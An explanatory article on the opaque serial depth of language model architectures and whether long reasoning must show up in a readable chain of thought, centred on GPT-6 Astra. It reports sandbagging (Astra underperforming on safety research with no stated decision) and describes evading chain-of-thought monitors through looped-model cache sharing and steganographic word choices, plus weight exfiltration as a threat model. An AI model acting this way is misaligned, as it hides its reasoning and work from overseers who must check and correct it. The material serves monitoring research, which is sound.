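The two groups disagree about some designs, such as a model that feeds back a weighted mixture of the embeddings of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this mixture interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't, because the model never received such mixtures in pretraining. After 1,000 of these steps, the model's depth is one forward pass if the mixtures count as interpretable and 1,000 forward passes if they don't.

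### A formula for standard transformers

NLS depth also uses more powerful gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. Multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the results and applying ReLU takes three steps under the DeepMind definition but one under NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues also fit two 16-bit activations into one 32-bit number and run some operations in parallel. For Gemma 3 1B, they calculate a bound of 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490.

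For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of the residual stream, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens and the brackets mean rounding up. Each layer has four matrix multiplications in sequence, two in the attention sublayer and two in the MLP, and each involves sums of about $d$ terms. Attention also adds up information from $S$ positions. The 17 covers everything else, including seven steps to compare positions using vectors of 128 numbers. The formula assumes that attention covers the whole text in every layer and that the inside of the MLP is four times as wide as the stream.

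A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens ($2^{17}$). Its depth is then

$$80\times(4\times13+17+17)=80\times86=6{,}880$$

Doubling the text length would add only 80 steps and doubling the width would add 320, but doubling the number of layers would double the total.

This figure is not comparable with the DeepMind bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the DeepMind bound is 11,662, but the formula gives only about 5,300. Comparing values across the two papers would therefore misleadingly make the 80-layer model look shallower than Gemma. Even within one paper, the values are upper bounds, which may exceed the true minimum by different amounts.

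Thresholds also depend on the unit. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, cites a proposal by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger. He would say a model relies mainly on text if information can't pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without becoming words. He counts about 400 such operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so the limit would allow 250 passes. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives about 8,000 operations per pass, which would allow only 12 passes.

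A single step of reasoning takes many of these operations. If a hop takes eight layers, as in some of the earlier examples, it takes 688 elementary steps in the 80-layer model. The 6,880 steps are then enough for ten hops, though the model may use far fewer.

### How designs compare

The table shows how the longest unreadable path grows in different designs. The last column applies this to the 80-layer model, with illustrative numbers of loops, thoughts and rounds.

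| Design | Depth grows with | 80-layer example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log d+\log S)$ | 6,880 |
| Looped transformer | Standard depth × number of loops | 27,520 with four loops |
| Recurrent network | $(L+S)\log d$ | About 1.7 million |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | Standard depth × number of latent thoughts | 6.9 million with 1,000 thoughts |
| Text diffusion, readable rounds | Standard depth | About 6,880 |
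| Text diffusion, unreadable rounds | Standard depth × number of rounds | About 330,000 with 48 rounds |

For each move up a layer or along the text, the recurrent figure counts only the 13 steps needed for one sum over the width. It applies to networks that must process tokens one after another. Some newer recurrent designs can also process them in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues point out that one of these, Mamba, can produce the same result with only a logarithmic increase in depth, much as adding numbers in pairs takes fewer serial steps than adding them one at a time.

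In a continuous latent chain of thought, such as Meta's COCONUT, the model's final hidden state becomes its next input without being turned into a token. If people can't interpret the hidden states, the depth available for unwritten reasoning is the depth of one forward pass multiplied by the number of thoughts. A model can also pass hidden states forward while writing ordinary text. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 combines each new token with the final hidden state from the previous position. This creates a long unreadable path alongside the readable text.

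Permanent memory could remove the limit. If a model stores activations, reads them in a later conversation, processes them further and stores them again, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can't bound its depth by the number of layers, the width or the length of the text.

Looping, a milder change, runs the same layers more than once. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Both models are small, but Ouro's tokens pass through twice as many layers as GPT-3's. Looping adds depth without using more memory for weights, but a looped model is no deeper than a conventional transformer with the same total number of layers, unless the loops share a KV cache, as discussed earlier.

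### DiffusionGemma, 28.6 or 1.1 times as deep

The choice of interpretable points matters most for text diffusion models, which write many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens. In every round, it predicts all of them, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It also passes a vector for each position to the next round, the average of all token embeddings weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities.

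People can read the tokens but not the vectors. If the vectors count as unreadable, the longest path runs through all the rounds, and Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 for the maximum of 48 rounds, 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model with the same basic architecture. If the vectors count as readable, the longest path covers a single round, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which reduces the higher value to about a third.

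To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping either the eight most probable tokens at each position or only those with a probability of at least 3%. DiffusionGemma still did as well on coding, mathematics and science tests. In 800 conversations, most tokens above the 3% cut-off matched or resembled a token that the model eventually wrote at or near the same position. The top eight included many that made no sense, because the model often assigned nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven were arbitrary.

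The results make the lower figure plausible for this model but don't prove it. Average scores could hide particular problems that depend on the discarded information, and the model may not use familiar words the way people do. Engels and colleagues say their argument isn't conclusive. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a model with high depth. They doubt that methods for interpreting hidden states can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

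### Long paths that do little

A long path may also contain very little computation. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers contains two normalisations that repeat many small calculations. Each normalisation adds 100 steps, or 12,200 in total, but it takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Without these normalisations, the longest path would be only 25% shorter, presumably because other long computations run alongside them.

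They considered gates that take two 256-bit values, which could hold all 16 numbers. A whole normalisation would then fit into one gate, but small learned parts of a network might too. A better measure might weight each path by how much computation it contains. For now, they suggest that developers justify such exceptions case by case.

Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also has a high value because it uses a recurrent form of attention. Sheffield and colleagues consider this increase a real concern, but a smaller one than the same increase from additional ordinary layers. Two models can thus have high values for reasons that differ greatly in importance, and the value alone doesn't indicate which reason applies.

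NLS depth also doesn't measure the amount of parallel computation. If many deeply recurrent models exchanged hidden states instead of text, together they could do far more unreadable computation with little increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total computation in such a group.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra's depth

Ordinary growth in depth is slow compared with these design changes. Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth in open models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it the same way, depth should double every three to four years. Running all of a model's layers twice would therefore add several years' worth of growth at once.

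In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't mention loops in that statement. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would confirm that Astra uses it. Raschka, writing after the release, considers looping highly likely but says there is no official confirmation. He notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement.

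The statement doesn't give an absolute depth either, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. If GPT-4's depth were 8,000 (an invented figure), Astra's could be anywhere from 4,000 to 16,000. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who keep a design secret report its depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly documented model.

GPT-4 may also be the wrong model for judging how much has changed. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. That increase would fit Astra's large gains in tests without chain of thought. Better training could also explain those gains, and Raschka thinks training and data account for most of Astra's progress.

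Greenblatt raised a further objection, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that Astra might have a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. The post guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. Experience with small looped models is mixed. According to Raschka, the developers of Nanbeige found that a third pass brought little benefit, slowed training and made it less stable. But a model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with varying numbers of loops, could afterwards run with 8, 32 or 64. Its score on HellaSwag levelled off after about eight loops, while its results in mathematics and programming continued to improve. Pachocki's statement does not settle Greenblatt's question of whether OpenAI could make Astra run many more loops productively with little or no extra training.

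## Does long reasoning have to appear in the written chain of thought?

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, give people a chance to check how a model reached a decision. Korbak and colleagues argue that this check can be reliable for hard tasks because a transformer has no other way to reason at length. Their argument has four premises:

1. Hard tasks require long chains of dependent steps.
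2. One forward pass has room for only a limited number of steps.
3. A longer chain must therefore pass through tokens that the model writes.
4. People can understand those tokens.

If all four are true, a model can't do long reasoning without leaving a readable trace. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to write out reasoning that the model could have done in its activations. Either can help a monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious content. But if a model reasons in text only by habit, harmless-looking text doesn't show that its reasoning was harmless. Even when writing is necessary, only part of the relevant reasoning may appear in the text.

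### Which tasks need long chains?

The argument depends on how many serial steps a task needs, which may have little to do with how hard people find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use planning in a Markov decision process as an example, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits can't solve this problem in general. This matters because elaborate misbehaviour would also require planning. But the result applies to exact solutions as problems grow ever larger, and a model may need only a good enough plan for a small problem.

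Tasks that look serial can also have shortcuts. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a forum post from September 2026, describes a test of random calculations such as "b = b - d", each of which may use earlier results. The model had to give the final value of one variable without writing anything else. On some long lists with a single variable, GPT-6 Astra seemed to predict the result from statistical regularities without doing all the steps. All the models scored lower on two new versions, one with only swaps and one with addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, in which every final value is possible. Even a list of swaps may not need a long chain, because a transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs.

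Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think such reasoning is likely needed for actions that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. Other dangerous actions may take very little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. For example, a model that already has permission to delete a company's records can do so without a long plan.

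### Two readings of unused depth

The number of layers limits how many serial steps a model can do in a single forward pass, but models seem to do fewer steps than the limit allows. A conventional 80-layer model has room for ten hops if each takes eight layers, whereas even Astra seems to manage only four or five when it has to recall the facts.

This gap can be reassuring, because if models chain few steps without writing them down, hard tasks force them to write out their reasoning long before they reach the limit of their architecture. Training on long chains of thought also left effective depth almost unchanged in the models that Hu and colleagues compared, so learning to reason in text doesn't automatically make a model reason more deeply between tokens.

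The same gap can be unsettling, because training could teach models to use the spare layers without any change in design, as a gradual curriculum did for the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling*. This could happen without anyone aiming for it. Developers lower the perplexity of base models with every generation, meaning that the models predict text better, and Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity.

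On both readings, today's models use only part of their depth, but the readings differ on how long this will last. Astra's results fit the second reading better. Although Pachocki put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, its 50% success horizon on the original calculation test was about seven times GPT-4's and four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model. On the new versions of the test, Astra led the other models by roughly a factor of three. Some of this lead may come from better shortcuts, but it shows that a model with a modest reported depth can still have more than a modest ability to reason without writing.

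Doubling a model's depth may also make its no-CoT time horizon about six times as long. That figure follows from an estimate, cited in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that the horizon doubles with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. The post's author has little confidence in the estimate's exact number and expects repeated passes through the same layers to help less than new layers. The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving, a signatory of Korbak and colleagues' paper, who asked experts in circuit complexity about limits on depth. They told him that such a limit is useful only if it is very low, and he calls one in the hundreds a "fake bound".

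### A path around the written tokens

Some looped models could let results return to the first layer without passing through text. In an ordinary model, the KV cache that attention reads from has a separate slot for every layer, so attention in layer 10 can't read what layer 60 stored. A looped model can also have a separate slot for every pass through its layers, or it can reuse slots to save memory, which could let an early pass read what a later pass stored for previous tokens.

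Huginn, a small looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has an option to reuse them. Suppose such a model makes ten passes per token but has only five slots:

1. On the first token, pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 had stored.
2. On the second token, pass 1 reads that slot and receives a result from pass 6 of the first token.
3. The model builds on this result for five more passes, and pass 6 stores the new result in the same slot.
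4. On the third token, pass 1 picks it up again.

Each token therefore adds five passes to the longest path. After 1,000 tokens, that path is about 5,000 passes long, although no single token gets more than ten. The written tokens could be filler while the reasoning continues in the cache. In that case, Korbak and colleagues would be wrong that information can return to earlier layers only through the chain of thought.

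Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this applies to Astra. The cache post points out that Pachocki's statement doesn't specify whether he measured depth for one token or a whole response. One commenter objects in a reply that OpenAI's statements would "border on outright lies" if Astra shared its cache this way, but finds the test results striking. Another commentator, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, says that models with a fixed number of loops normally have a separate cache for each pass, and that sharing tends to be unreliable.

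The test results can't establish whether Astra uses a shared cache. Each calculation uses only values from earlier in the list, so a model with a shared cache could update a running result as it reads, but better training could also explain why an ordinary model does well. Astra's gains on competition maths levelled off at about 500 filler tokens, which is weak evidence against sharing. If each filler token added usable serial steps, one might expect the gains to continue, unless more steps wouldn't help with those problems.

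Researchers might be able to read the states between passes instead. One reply to the post on Astra's architecture argues that if a model can stop after any pass, each pass has to leave a state that the model could turn into a token. The reply also argues that reading these tokens would be much worse for monitoring than reading a chain of thought, because isolated tokens don't form a connected explanation.

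### What the tokens have to reveal

When a result does pass through a token, the token has to encode it but doesn't have to describe the step openly. For example, a model tracking whether a count is odd or even could write "so" for odd and "thus" for even in an explanation of something else, and later forward passes could recover the result from that word. This way of hiding information in ordinary text is called steganography. Korbak and colleagues accept that models could give tokens meanings that people can't decode, but they expect models to use words much as people do, because models learn language from human text.

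An accurate chain of thought can also leave out many reasoning steps, and it can leave out more as the model performs more dependent steps in each forward pass. For example, a 50-step chain needs only about ten written results if the model can take five dependent steps per pass, and about five if it can take ten.

### Astra's shorter chains of thought

Whether people can understand the chain of thought depends on training. Korbak and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning could lead models away from readable language, since it rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. Training a model to make its chain of thought look good could also make it a less faithful account of the model's reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported early evidence that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and that longer reasoning and further training made control harder.

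Astra departed from this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release in September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no evidence of steganographic reasoning. It also stressed that the findings came largely from tests that told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

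OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests how well models can control their chain of thought by adding an instruction about it to ordinary exam questions, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except a history question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. A question like that takes little serial reasoning, so the example doesn't contradict the claim that long serial reasoning must pass through text.

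Astra's chains of thought were also less informative when nobody asked it to hide anything, mostly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought from both models. It remained in two others, where a change the researchers had made to the task affected Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a different, plausible reason for them. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words.

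This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument better than the overall decline suggests. Monitors can mostly follow Astra when it writes at length. But the argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing, and there are fewer of these for Astra than for earlier models. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

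In September, OpenAI didn't know why Astra had become better at controlling its chain of thought. Its researchers were "quite confident" that architecture changes weren't responsible, and fairly confident that they hadn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. This control had increased during reinforcement learning and was correlated with the ability to answer without a chain of thought.

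By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They also found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, one caveat of the study is that models with more control weren't always better at evading monitors. Several causes probably contributed to Astra's decline, and better pretraining may explain some of it without any change in design.

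Missing reasoning can also make a model's behaviour hard to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra underperforming on safety research, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do so. However, one of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

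### What developers could track

A developer that wants to rely on the chain of thought needs to know what a model can do without it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) includes this question in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. The developer would also have to keep the chain of thought readable or train another model to translate it.

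More capable models usually do better without a chain of thought too. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends comparing gains made without a chain of thought to gains in overall ability. If earlier models gained one point on tests without a chain of thought for every two points of overall ability, a new design that gained three points on those tests and only two overall would be well above the trend. The proposal also recommends fine-tuning models on similar tasks before testing them. Fine-tuning could also show whether training can make use of spare layers, which a test of the unmodified model might miss.

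Redwood Research also asks companies to report opaque serial depth. The reports would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They could do this by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, as long as employees could also tell them about any false statements. Depth doesn't change when a model learns to use more of its layers, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend measuring it alongside no-CoT ability and monitorability.

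Direct tests ask whether a monitor can follow the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds, which OpenAI used for Astra:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
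- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the result, for example whether a program cheats on its tests.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer resources: a language model rates how easy a chain of thought is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the text to see whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the model may have reached it without relying on what it wrote. Redwood Research also suggests examining real cases of misbehaviour to find the largest steps of reasoning missing from the text.

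Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish such results and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. They don't recommend protecting the chain of thought in every case, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might adopt less readable designs even if OpenAI went no further.

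OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also studying monitors that read activations. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. Keeping more of the reasoning in text this way makes the model easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to reach the same result.
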